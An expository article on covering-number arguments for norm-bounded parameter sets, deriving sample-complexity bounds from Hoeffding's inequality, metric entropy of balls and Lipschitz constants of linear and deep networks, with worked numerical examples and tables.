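# Covering-number arguments for norm-bounded parameter sets and the sample-complexity bounds they give

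## What a generalisation guarantee has to prove

A covering-number argument is a proof method in statistical learning theory, which studies when a model that fits its training data will also do well on new data. It applies to models with continuously adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, which have infinitely many possible settings. The argument replaces this infinite set with a finite grid, shows that performance on the training data is close to performance on new data at every grid point, and extends the conclusion to the settings in between. The result is a sample-complexity bound, which gives a number of training examples large enough for the guarantee to hold. That number can be reasonable for models with few parameters, but for large networks it is usually far larger than the available dataset.

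The set-up is the same throughout the theory. An example z is typically an input together with its correct label, say a photograph and the word "cat". The n training examples z₁, …, zₙ come independently from a single probability distribution, which nobody knows. A model is a setting θ of d numerical parameters, and a loss function ℓ(θ, z) scores the model on the example z, from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst possible one. Under the simplest choice, the zero-one loss, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, so that the average loss is just the error rate. Two averages matter:

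population loss: L(θ) = the average of ℓ(θ, z) over fresh examples z from the distribution

empirical loss: L̂(θ) = (ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)) / n

Users of the model care about its population loss L(θ) but can compute only its empirical loss L̂(θ). The difference L(θ) − L̂(θ) is the generalisation gap. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), point out that the gap is worth studying because population loss is, tautologically, empirical loss plus the gap. Training reduces the empirical loss, so a generalisation guarantee has to bound the gap.

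The guarantees in question hold for every distribution, including those with rare cases that a sample will miss. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, explain how this is possible with an example about predicting the quality of coffee. A taster who avoids coffee that costs less than one euro has no data on cheap coffee and cannot learn to rate it. But the same taster will hardly ever meet cheap coffee in future, so mistakes about it add next to nothing to the population loss. This reasoning requires future examples to come from the same source as the training examples, a condition that is easy to break. Hardt and Recht describe replications in which researchers used the original procedure to rebuild the test sets of two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every model they tried did markedly worse on the new images, and the bounds discussed here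 do not cover that drop.

### One model, fixed before the data arrive

Suppose first that there is only one model, and that someone wrote down its parameters before seeing any of the n examples. Its losses on those examples are then n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean L(θ), and the empirical loss is their average. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, proved that such averages rarely stray far from their mean:

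P( |L(θ) − L̂(θ)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the exponent is −5 and the right-hand side is about 0.013. This means that for at most about 1.3% of samples, the error rate on the sample differs from the true error rate by more than 5 percentage points. If the model gets 20% of the 1,000 examples wrong, its true error rate is between 15% and 25% unless the sample is one of those. Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), with natural logarithms here and below. For δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, ε is about 0.043. Halving ε at the same δ takes four times as many examples.

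The guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters. A network with a trillion parameters gets the same guarantee as a model with one, provided its parameters were fixed beforehand, so a fresh test set of modest size can measure the error rate of a very large model. Hoeffding's inequality cannot be improved much in its general form. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, notes that Hoeffding's results were not improved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted certain missing factors.

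### The luckiest of a thousand guessers

Training does not work like this, of course. It picks the model by looking at the examples, and the inequality then no longer applies.

Suppose a task has two possible labels and we have 1,000 guessers, each a fixed rule made by tossing a coin for every possible input. On fresh inputs, every guesser is wrong half the time. On a sample of 1,000 examples, a given guesser makes 500 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The chance that it makes 450 or fewer is roughly 0.0009, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 guessers does that well is about 58%. The best scorer therefore typically has an empirical loss near 0.45 and a population loss of 0.50. Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a gap beyond 0.05 at no more than 1.3% for a single guesser chosen before seeing the sample, but a gap of about that size is normal for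 the guesser chosen because it scored best.

The effect is more obvious with less data. If 1,024 guessers each label ten examples, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets every label right. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) mentions a well-known cartoon about the same problem in science. If researchers test enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, one colour will eventually pass the usual test of significance.

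The proof fails where it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which needs the n losses to be independent, with the population loss as their mean. When the choice of θ depends on all n examples, the loss on the first example also depends on the other n − 1 through θ. Its mean drops below L(θ) because the selection favoured models that happened to do well on that example.

### A guarantee for every model on a list

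A generalisation guarantee has to cover every model in the set at once. Each fixed model has its own collection of misleading samples, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of drawing one of them. If the sample avoids the misleading collections of all the models, the gap is small for whichever model is chosen, however it is chosen. Uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is small for every model in the set simultaneously. This is stronger than saying that the gap is probably small for each model taken separately, which is true of the thousand guessers but does not guarantee a small gap for a model chosen using the sample.

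For a finite set of M models the proof takes three lines. It uses the union bound, the elementary fact that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Let the i-th event be that model i has a gap larger than ε in absolute value. Each event has probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²), so

P( some model has a gap larger than ε ) ≤ 2M·exp(−2nε²)

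Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M models satisfies

|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ √( (log M + log(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Petersen and Zech prove the result in this form, with an extra factor for losses whose range does not have length 1. Hardt and Recht give a version with n in place of 2n, which is weaker by a factor of about 1.4.

For the thousand guessers, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.073. The winner's typical gap is 0.05, somewhat below the bound.

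The bound is useful because it depends on M only through log M. Hoeffding's inequality gives each model a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in n, so having a thousand times as many models requires only a fixed number of extra examples for the same guarantee. In general, the logarithm can't be removed. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on scoring machine-learning competitions, shows that there are sets of k models, fixed in advance, for which no method can estimate the best population loss with a worst-case expected error below the order of √(log k / n). Similarly, among a large number M of independent coin-tossing rules, the winner's gap grows like √(log M / (2n)), which is the bound's leading term. The union bound is much looser when models resemble one another. A thousand copies of a single model share the same misleading samples, which the union bound counts a thousand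 times.

Uniform convergence also justifies the usual practice of choosing the model with the lowest empirical loss. If every gap between empirical and population loss is at most ε, the chosen model's population loss is at most ε above its empirical loss. That empirical loss is no higher than the empirical loss of the best model in the set, which is at most ε above the best model's population loss. The chosen model's population loss is therefore within 2ε of the best model's. The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* give the finite-class result in this doubled form, as √((2/n)·log(2M/δ)).

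### What has to be on the list

The M models must be on the list before the data arrive, and the list must include everything the selection procedure could produce. An example from Hardt and Recht shows why the second condition matters. Suppose we keep only those of the thousand guessers that beat 50% on the sample, and predict by majority vote among them. Each is only slightly better than chance on the sample, but the vote combines their advantages. With 1,000 guessers and 1,000 examples, the majority vote has an empirical loss of about 0.29, by a normal approximation. Its population loss is still 0.50, because the guessers' predictions are random.

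The gap is now 0.21, almost three times the bound of 0.073. The bound doesn't apply here because the majority vote was not one of the thousand models. To cover it, the list has to include the majority vote of every subset of the guessers, which is up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models. Then log M is 693 and the bound rises to 0.59, which is valid but almost useless.

A version of this trick works on real benchmarks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random routers, each of which sends every prompt to one of two language models. They used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new record scores, the final router came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When it revealed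 the task-by-task results of every router that no earlier submission dominated, this happened in 95.2% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the problem. The image-benchmark replications are reassuring here, because models kept their order on the new test sets even though their scores fell.

### Counting the examples

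Turned around, the finite-class bound states how much data is enough. The gap is at most ε for all M models, with probability at least 1 − δ, as soon as

n ≥ (log M + log(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

Sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices, or in a lower bound the number that is necessary, for a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 the formulas give these values:

| Number of models M | Bound on the gap at n = 1,000 | Examples sufficient for a gap of 0.05 |
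|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 2,120 |
| 1 million | 0.094 | 3,501 |
| 1 billion | 0.110 | 4,883 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.590 | 139,368 |

Multiplying M, the number of models, by a thousand adds about 1,382 to the number of examples required. Reducing the gap from 0.05 to 0.005 has a much larger effect, multiplying every number in the last column by a hundred.

A bound can also be too large to be informative. Hardt and Recht extend the finite-class argument to an analyst who submits k models one after another, choosing each based on the earlier scores. Every score is one of n + 1 possible error counts, so a list of at most (n + 1)ᵏ models contains everything the analyst could submit. With k = n = 1,000, the bound on the gap is 1.86. The loss never exceeds 1, so the gap is already known to be below 1.86. A bound that is no smaller than the largest value the loss can take is vacuous,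 meaning that it is true but rules nothing out.

### From a list to a continuum

The union bound gives no useful guarantee for a model with real-valued parameters, because the model belongs to an infinite set. The sum has infinitely many terms, each with the same positive bound 2·exp(−2nε²), so it diverges, and log M is infinite.

A computer stores every parameter in finitely many bits, so the set of possible parameter settings is finite in practice, and the union bound does give a theorem. With 32 bits for each of 1,000 parameters, there are 2³²⁰⁰⁰ settings and log M is about 22,181. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 then takes about 4.4 million examples, for a model that is tiny by current standards. Storing the same parameters in 64 bits would double the requirement, although the extra digits hardly change what the model does. The union bound is loosest when settings are near-copies of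 one another, as nearly all of these are.

Uniform convergence is false for some infinite sets, so a better method of proof would not always help. Petersen and Zech give the example of classifiers with a single parameter w, which label a number x by whether sin(wx) is negative. For any N, there are N points on which these classifiers can produce every possible pattern of labels. Suppose the distribution is uniform over such points, with N far larger than n. Then, for any sample, some value of w gets every training example right and every other point wrong, so its generalisation gap is close to 1. Even with one parameter, uniform convergence can fail for any sample size if small changes in the parameter can rearrange the labels without limit.

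The covering argument excludes such cases by assuming that the parameters lie in a ball of radius R and that the loss on any input changes by at most K per unit of distance moved in parameter space. The first step is to choose a finite grid, or cover, such that every setting in the ball is within a distance r of some grid point. The second is to apply Hoeffding's inequality at each grid point, which is valid because the grid does not depend on the data. The third is to add up the failure probabilities by the union bound, with the number of grid points in the role of M. The last is to extend the bound from each grid point to the settings within r of it. The population loss and the empirical loss each change by at most Kr over that distance, so the gap between them changes by at most 2Kr. A smaller r reduces the 2Kr term but requires a larger grid.

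## How many points it takes to cover a ball of parameters

The number of examples the covering argument requires depends on the logarithm of the number of grid points. For a ball of radius R in d dimensions, the smallest grid with a point within distance r of every parameter setting has between (R/r)ᵈ and (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ points. Both bounds come from comparing volumes. The number of points therefore grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d, and its logarithm grows in proportion to d.

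### Covers and packings

Until the last part of this section, distance means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding parameters of two settings. The ball of radius R consists of all parameter settings within distance R of a fixed centre, such as the one where every parameter is zero.

A cover of a set at radius r is a finite collection of points such that every member of the set lies within distance r of at least one of them. The covering number N(r) is the number of points in the smallest such cover, and its logarithm is the set's metric entropy at radius r.

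Andrei Kolmogorov introduced this quantity in 1956 under the name ε-entropy, with logarithms to base 2. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, his motivation came from information theory. His original purpose was to investigate whether functions of three or more variables can be built by composing functions of fewer variables, a question closely connected with Hilbert's thirteenth problem. The standard early reference is Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's 1959 article *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*. It deals with sets of functions, whereas the sets here contain lists of d numbers. In the study of dynamical systems, "metric entropy" means the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy instead, as *Entropy numbers of finite dimensional mixed-norm balls and function space embeddings* (2019) notes.

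Definitions differ on whether the points of a cover must belong to the set. Szepesvári and Chandak (2023), in *Packing and Covering Numbers*, allow points outside the set and call a cover with no such points an "inside cover". At r = 1, one point at the centre is enough to cover a circle of radius 1, but three are needed if they must lie on the circle. The covering argument may need an inside cover, because its assumption that the loss changes slowly may hold only inside the ball of parameters. This requirement makes little difference to the count. An exercise in Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) is to prove that any cover at radius r/2 yields an inside cover at radius r with no more points. Each outside point can be replaced by any member of the set within r/2 of it, or dropped if there is no such member.

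Finding the exact covering number is hard even for a disc in the plane. Packings are easier to work with. A packing at radius r is a collection of points in the set, every two of which are more than r apart, and the packing number P(r) is the size of the largest such collection.

Every maximal packing, meaning one to which no further member can be added, is also a cover. If some member θ of the set were more than r away from every point of the packing, θ could be added to it, which would contradict its maximality. So every member lies within r of a point of the packing, and N(r) ≤ P(r). The proof also gives a way to construct a cover by choosing members one at a time, each more than r away from all those already chosen, until no candidates remain.

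Packing numbers also give a lower bound on covering numbers. A ball of radius r cannot contain two points that are more than 2r apart, so a cover at radius r must use a different ball for each point of a packing at radius 2r. Hence P(2r) ≤ N(r), and the covering and packing numbers agree up to a factor of 2 in the radius.

### Comparing volumes

In d dimensions, a ball of radius R has volume c·Rᵈ, where c depends only on d. Neither proof needs the value of c.

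For the lower bound, suppose N balls of radius r cover the ball of radius R in d dimensions, and let c be the volume of the unit ball. The N balls have total volume N·c·rᵈ, which must be at least c·Rᵈ, the volume of the ball they cover. Therefore N ≥ (R/r)ᵈ.

For the upper bound, take a maximal packing of the ball at radius r, with P points, and place a ball of radius r/2 around each point. No two of these small balls overlap, because a shared point would be within r/2 of both centres, and the centres would then be at most r apart. All the small balls fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2, since their centres are within R of the origin. Their total volume is therefore no more than the volume of that larger ball:

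P·c·(r/2)ᵈ ≤ c·(R + r/2)ᵈ

Dividing by c·(r/2)ᵈ gives P ≤ (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ. The packing is also a cover, so the covering number obeys the same bound. If r is at most R, then 1 is at most R/r, and the bound simplifies further:

(R/r)ᵈ ≤ N(r) ≤ (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ ≤ (3R/r)ᵈ

If r is larger than R, one point at the centre covers everything.

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) proved the bound (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof is part of a library of about 30,000 lines, for which people planned the proofs and an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote most of the formal detail. Lean does not check whether a formal statement expresses what its writers meant. In three places, people found errors in statements that the AI had repeatedly judged sound. One was a bound that required control of how fast covering numbers grow when the radius halves. A separate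 Lean proof, *Covering number of the unit Euclidean ball*, uses the packing argument above to prove a bound of (3/r)ᵈ, rounded up to a whole number, for R = 1.

The argument works for any norm, provided that the same norm defines the ball and measures the distance. A norm measures a vector's length, scales with the vector, and obeys the triangle inequality. The proof uses the triangle inequality and two facts about volume, which hold for every norm. Multiplying a ball's radius by t multiplies its volume by tᵈ, and moving a ball does not change its volume. *Advanced Statistical Theory I* (Rinaldo and Choe, 2016) states the result for any norm.

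Under the ℓ∞ norm, for example, the length of a vector is its largest coordinate in absolute value. The ball of radius R is a cube with side length 2R, and the covering balls are cubes with side length 2r. If R/r is a whole number, (R/r)ᵈ small cubes fill the large one without overlapping, so the covering number equals the lower bound.

### From one dimension to ten

In one dimension, the ball is the interval from −R to R. If r is a tenth of R, ten points cover the interval, at −0.9R, −0.7R and so on up to 0.9R. The lower bound is also 10, and the upper bound is 21.

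In two dimensions the bounds are 100 and 441. For a coarser cover, with r equal to half of R, the bounds are 4 and 25, and the exact number is 7, with one disc in the middle and six around it. Six discs are not enough, because they would need a radius of about 0.556R.

In ten dimensions, with r again a tenth of R, any cover needs at least 10 billion points, because each small ball has only one ten-billionth of the volume of the large one. The upper bound on the size of the smallest cover is about 17 trillion. At d = 100, the lower bound is 10¹⁰⁰.

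Only the logarithm of the number of points enters the union bound, and with r = R/10 it is between 2.30 and 3.04 per parameter in every dimension. Dividing r by ten to make the grid finer adds only about 2.3 per parameter.

This improves on counting every setting that a computer can store, which gave a logarithm of about 22,181 for 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each. If those parameters lie in a ball of radius R, the logarithm of the cover's size is at most 3,045 for r = R/10 and at most 7,601 for r = R/1,000.

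Metric entropy also measures how many bits it takes to describe a setting. Suppose a code assigns a string of bits to every member of a set, and any two members with the same string are at most r apart. Vershynin proves that the shortest such code needs at least log₂ N(r) bits and at most log₂ N(r/2), rounded up. For the ball with r = R/10, that is between 3.3 and 5.4 bits per parameter.

### The axis-aligned grid

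The volume argument proves that a small cover exists, but the cover it produces has no regular pattern. The obvious alternative is a grid of evenly spaced values along each axis. To build it, we enclose the ball in a cube with sides of length 2R, divide each side into m equal parts, and use the centres of the resulting mᵈ small cubes as grid points. The farthest points from each centre are the corners of its small cube, at distance R√d/m. This distance is at most r when m is at least R√d/r, so the grid needs about (R√d/r)ᵈ points.

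The logarithm of this number is d·log(R/r) + d·log √d. Compared with the lower bound, the grid costs an extra log √d per parameter, which is 1.15 at d = 10 and 6.9 at d = one million. The natural logarithm of the number of points, again with r = R/10, comes out as follows:

| Parameters d | Lower bound for any cover | Upper bound from volumes | Axis-aligned grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
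| 2 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| 1 million | 2.30 million | 3.04 million | 9.21 million |

In up to four dimensions, the grid has fewer points than the upper bound from the volume argument, because √d is at most 2. With a million parameters, the logarithm of the number of grid points is three times the logarithm of that bound.

A grid over the enclosing cube wastes points in the corners, outside the ball. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its cube. Vershynin's estimates of the volume of a ball imply that a d-dimensional ball fills at most a fraction (e/√d)ᵈ of its cube, so nearly all grid points in a high-dimensional cube are far from the ball.

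Discarding the grid points outside the ball removes most of the excess over the volume bound. Vershynin takes a grid with spacing r/√d and keeps only the points inside the ball. These still form a cover, because rounding every coordinate towards zero moves a setting by less than r and cannot take it out of the ball. There are at most eᵈ·(1 + 2R/r)ᵈ of them, so the logarithm exceeds the volume bound by at most 1 per parameter, however large d is. The grid is also convenient in computation, since rounding finds a nearby grid point immediately, whereas a packing built point by point would be an exponentially long list to store and search. The covering argument itself involves no such search, because it uses only the existence of a cover.

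### How much a better arrangement could save

The upper and lower volume bounds differ by a factor of slightly more than 2ᵈ. Research on covering d-dimensional space with equal balls shows that the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to the true covering number when R is much larger than r.

The density of such a covering is the average number of balls that contain a point, so a density of 1 would mean no overlap. *Covering large-dimensional Euclidean spaces by random translates of a given convex body* (Bukh, Gao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in high dimensions the density must be at least about 0.22·d, and that the best known coverings achieve about (d·log d)/2. The second figure comes from Dumer's *Covering spheres with spheres* (2007), which halved the previous record.

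To cover a ball of parameters of radius R in d dimensions, we can take a covering of all space by balls of radius r, with density D, and shift it at random. Only balls centred within R + r of the origin can reach the ball of parameters, and on average there are D·(1 + R/r)ᵈ of these. Some shift has no more than this average number, so N(r), the number of points needed, is at most D·(1 + R/r)ᵈ if the points may lie up to r outside the ball of parameters.

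With a million parameters and r = R/10, D is roughly 7 million, but its logarithm is only about 16. The metric entropy is therefore at most about 2.40 million, compared with the bound of 3.04 million from the packing proof. The lower bound is 2.30 million, so a better arrangement of points can reduce the packing bound by at most about a quarter, and the metric entropy still grows in proportion to d.

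### Other shapes and other distances

Changing the set can reduce the number of points far more. If the parameters form a matrix of low rank, for instance, they have fewer degrees of freedom than entries. For a × b matrices of rank k whose squared entries sum to at most 1, Vershynin bounds the number of points by (C/r)^((a + b + 1)k), where C is a constant. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of rank 5, the exponent is 10,005 instead of a million.

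The shape of the ball matters as well when one norm limits the parameters and another measures the distance between them. The volume argument still works, but the volumes of the two unit balls no longer cancel. If B is the unit ball of the norm that limits the parameters and B′ is the unit ball of the norm that measures distance, the lower bound becomes

N(r) ≥ (R/r)ᵈ · vol(B)/vol(B′)

Suppose each parameter lies between −R and R, so the set is a cube, and distance is Euclidean. *Random Process and Metric Entropy* (Chen and Wang, 2022) bounds the metric entropy between d·log(R√d/(2r)) and d·log(3R√d/r). The extra d·log √d is unavoidable for this set. An axis-aligned grid is wasteful for covering a ball but close to the best cover of a cube.

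A limit on the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, allows a smaller set of parameters than the same limit on the Euclidean norm. In d dimensions, the ℓ1 ball of radius R has 2d corners, each with one parameter at R or −R and the rest at zero. It lies inside the Euclidean ball of the same radius and touches its surface only at those corners. In ten dimensions, its volume is about 1/9,000 of the Euclidean ball's.

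Vershynin shows that for every whole number k, at most (2d)ᵏ points cover this set at Euclidean radius R/√k. The points are averages of k corners, with repetition allowed, and a random-sampling argument shows that every member of the set is close enough to one of them. Choosing k to be (R/r)², rounded up, gives

log N(r) ≤ ⌈(R/r)²⌉ · log(2d)

With a million parameters and r = R/10, this is about 1,451, while the figure for the Euclidean ball is at least 2.3 million. The volume comparison does not show this difference, because its lower bound for the ℓ1 ball is less than one point. Chen and Wang obtain a bound of the same order by another method and cite the small size of the ℓ1 ball as one reason ℓ1 penalties work in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of the sampling bound in Lean for the predictions of linear models with an ℓ1 limit on their parameters.

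This bound saves points only when the cover is coarse and there are many parameters, because it grows with the square of R/r instead of its logarithm. With ten parameters and r = R/10, it is about 300, ten times the volume bound for the whole Euclidean ball. With a million parameters and r = R/1,000, it is 14.5 million, while the logarithm of the covering number for the surrounding Euclidean ball is at most 7.6 million. For balls and distances from the whole family of ℓp norms, which includes ℓ1, Euclidean and ℓ∞, the right sizes are known up to constant factors. Kossaczká and Vybíral (2018), in *Entropy numbers of finite-dimensional embeddings*, credit this result to Carsten Schütt's work of 1984, with later improvements by others.

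## From nearby parameters to nearby losses

A cover of the ball of parameters limits distances between lists of numbers, but a generalisation guarantee is about losses. Two settings that differ by 0.001 in every weight may have almost the same loss on every example, or very different losses if the network magnifies small changes. The Lipschitz constant K limits this magnification. For any two settings θ and θ′ in the ball and any example z,

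|ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ′, z)| ≤ K · ‖θ − θ′‖

If a set of grid points covers the ball at radius r/K, every setting θ is within r/K of some grid point θ′, so the two losses differ by at most K · (r/K) = r on every example. If we measure the distance between two loss functions by their largest difference on any example, the grid points' loss functions cover all the loss functions at radius r. Petersen and Zech state the general rule that a map with Lipschitz constant K turns a cover at radius r into a cover of the map's outputs at radius Kr, with no more points.

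Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call a set of functions with this property Lipschitz-parameterised. Their definition allows any norm on the parameters, which causes no difficulty because the volume bound on covers of a ball holds for every norm. For a ball of radius R and r at most KR, the number of loss functions in the cover is at most (3KR/r)ᵈ, so that

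log N(r) ≤ d · log(3KR/r)

Multiplying K by ten adds about 2.3 per parameter to this bound, the same as dividing r by ten, so a very large K increases the bound much less than its size suggests.

The bound can overcount, because different parameter settings can give the same loss function. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, together with all their weights, changes the list of parameters but not the network's output.

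### A linear model

A linear model predicts θ·x, the sum of the inputs weighted by the parameters. The predictions of θ and θ′ differ by (θ − θ′)·x, which is at most ‖θ − θ′‖ · ‖x‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the loss changes by at most λ per unit of change in the prediction, then K is λ times the length of the longest input. For the absolute error capped at 1, λ = 1.

K depends on the scale of the inputs. If no input is longer than 1 and λ = 1, then K = 1. A colour image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and if they lie between 0 and 1, its length can be as much as √3,072, or about 55. Raising K from 1 to 55 adds ln 55 ≈ 4.0 per parameter to the logarithm of the cover's size. Dividing every image by 55 would not improve the bound, because the model would need parameters 55 times larger to make the same predictions, and the bound depends on the product KR, which would stay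 the same.

For a linear model, K does not depend on the size of the parameters, but it does when one parameter multiplies another. Suppose a model with parameters a and b outputs a·b·x. Changing a by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01·b·x, which can be arbitrarily large if b is unbounded. K is finite on any ball of parameters, but it grows with the ball's radius.

### Changing one layer at a time

Each layer of a deep network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of parameters, called a weight matrix, and then applies a fixed activation function to every coordinate. The most common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never lengthens a vector or moves two vectors further apart, so only the weight matrices can magnify a change. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

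Long and Sedghi derive K for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. In their basic setting, every input has length at most 1, every initial weight matrix has spectral norm 1, and a fixed final step of norm 1 reduces the last layer's output to a single score. The distance between two parameter settings is the sum, over the D trainable layers, of the spectral norm of the difference between their weight matrices. We write β for the radius of the ball around the initial weights in this distance, since R is the Euclidean radius.

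Suppose that two networks differ only in layer j, where one has the matrix Wⱼ and the other has Vⱼ. Both networks feed the same vector into layer j, and its length is at most the product of the spectral norms of the earlier layers. The outputs of layer j therefore differ by at most ‖Wⱼ − Vⱼ‖ times this product. Each later layer stretches the difference by at most its own spectral norm. The final scores differ by at most

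‖Wⱼ − Vⱼ‖ × (product of the spectral norms of all the other layers)

A layer whose matrix has moved by βᵢ from its initial value has spectral norm at most 1 + βᵢ. The βᵢ add up to at most β, so the product of these bounds over the D layers is largest when the βᵢ are all equal. The product is then at most (1 + β/D)ᴰ, which is less than e^β for any number of layers. Since the loss changes by at most λ per unit of change in the score, moving one layer's matrix changes the loss by at most λe^β times the distance moved.

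If the networks differ in every layer, we can turn one into the other by replacing one layer at a time and adding up the changes:

|ℓ(W, z) − ℓ(V, z)| ≤ λe^β · (‖W₁ − V₁‖ + … + ‖W_D − V_D‖)

Here Long and Sedghi switch each layer from W to V all at once, and a network with some layers from W and others from V can be as far as 2β from the initial weights, outside the ball where the constant applies. The result is still correct, because the straight line from W to V stays inside the ball and we can follow it in many small steps, replacing the layers one at a time within each step. The mixed networks are then at most an arbitrarily small distance outside the ball, and the constant is still λe^β.

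With ten layers, β = 5 and λ = 1, the product (1 + β/D)ᴰ is 58 and e^β is 148. The logarithm of K is β + log λ, so the exponential adds only a term linear in β to the metric entropy, which is at most d·(β + log(3λβ/r)). Neither K nor d depends on the number of pixels. Ten layers with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels have 368,640 weights for images of any size, while a single fully connected layer between two arrays of 32 × 32 × 64 numbers has 4.3 billion.

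However, β can be large even when no weight has moved far. Long and Sedghi consider the case where every layer starts as the identity map and every weight then increases by the same amount. For the ten-layer network above, an increase of 0.01 changes each layer by 5.76 in spectral norm, ignoring effects at the edges of the image, so β is 57.6. The factor e^β adds 57.6 per parameter to the metric entropy, and the sharper factor (1 + β/D)ᴰ adds 19.1. This is a bad case because all the changes reinforce one another, while changes with random signs would largely cancel.

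The constant also grows if the initial matrices stretch their inputs. For initial spectral norms of up to 1 + ν and inputs of length up to χ, Long and Sedghi obtain the constant λχ(1 + ν + β/D)ᴰ. With ten layers, β = 5 and λ = χ = 1, this is about 9,500 for initial norms of 2, compared with 58 for initial norms of 1.

### Limiting each weight and rounding it

It is also possible to limit every weight separately. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, consider ReLU networks of depth D and width w whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. Every weight has absolute value at most B, where B is at least 1, and so does every bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. The distance between two networks is the largest change in any single weight or bias. The Lipschitz constant of the output is then at most

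K = D · (w + 1)ᴰ · B^(D−1)

The lemma comes from *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024). The argument first bounds the size of the numbers inside the network. A unit adds up at most w numbers, each multiplied by a weight of at most B, and then adds a bias of at most B. Each layer therefore increases the bound by a factor of at most (w + 1)B, so after k layers the numbers are at most ((w + 1)B)ᵏ.

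If every weight and bias changes by at most t, the changes in layer k alter each of its units by at most (w + 1)ᵏ · B^(k−1) · t, because the numbers entering the layer are at most ((w + 1)B)^(k−1). Each later layer multiplies this difference by at most wB, so layer k contributes at most (w + 1)ᴰ · B^(D−1) · t to the change in the output. Adding the contributions of all D layers gives the factor D.

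For a network with five layers, a width of 1,000 and weights between −1 and 1, K is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Its logarithm adds 36 to the metric entropy per parameter. Petersen and Zech instead change one weight at a time, in a proof that also covers other activation functions. Their constant for a network of this size is about 6 × 10¹⁹, which adds another 9 per parameter.

The figure of 5 × 10¹⁵ for K is almost exactly right for this set of networks. If every weight and every input is 1 and the biases are zero, each layer multiplies its input by 1,000 and the output is 10¹⁵. Lowering every weight by a tiny amount t then lowers the output by about 5 × 10¹⁵ · t. K is this large because the set includes networks like this one, which no one would get from training on a normal task. A limit on each weight doesn't account for cancellation between weights. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of ones has spectral norm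 1,000, but if the signs are random the spectral norm is only about 63.

To build a cover, Ou and Bölcskei round every weight towards zero to b binary places. With three places, for example, 0.7 becomes 0.625. No weight moves by more than 2⁻ᵇ or leaves its permitted range, so rounding changes any network's output by at most K · 2⁻ᵇ. Setting b to log₂(K/r), rounded up, keeps the output error to at most r.

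In the example, an error of 0.01 requires 59 binary places. A weight between −1 and 1 can then take about 2⁶⁰ values, so each parameter adds 41.6 to the logarithm of the cover's size. A network with 1,000 inputs, four hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has about 4 million parameters, which brings the logarithm to 167 million.

Ou and Bölcskei's general bound applies to all networks of at most the given depth and width at once. For r below 1/2, it is

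log N(r) ≤ 30 · w²D · log((w + 1)ᴰ · Bᴰ / r)

This gives 5.9 billion for the example, about 35 times the direct count, mostly because of loose simplifications in the algebra. The bound still has the right form, because Ou and Bölcskei also prove a lower bound that matches it up to a constant factor when the depth and width are at least 60.

The table below gives the logarithm of the cover's size per parameter for the models so far, with λ = 1 and r = 0.01. Each K refers to a different distance between settings, so the last column gives the fair comparison.

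| Models | Limit on the parameters | K | Logarithm per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, inputs no longer than 1 | Euclidean norm at most 1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Linear, 3,072 pixel values from 0 to 1 | Euclidean norm at most 1 | 55 | 9.3 |
| Ten-layer convolutional network | β = 5 | 148 | 11.9 |
| Five-layer network of width 1,000 | Every weight from −1 to 1 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 41.6 |

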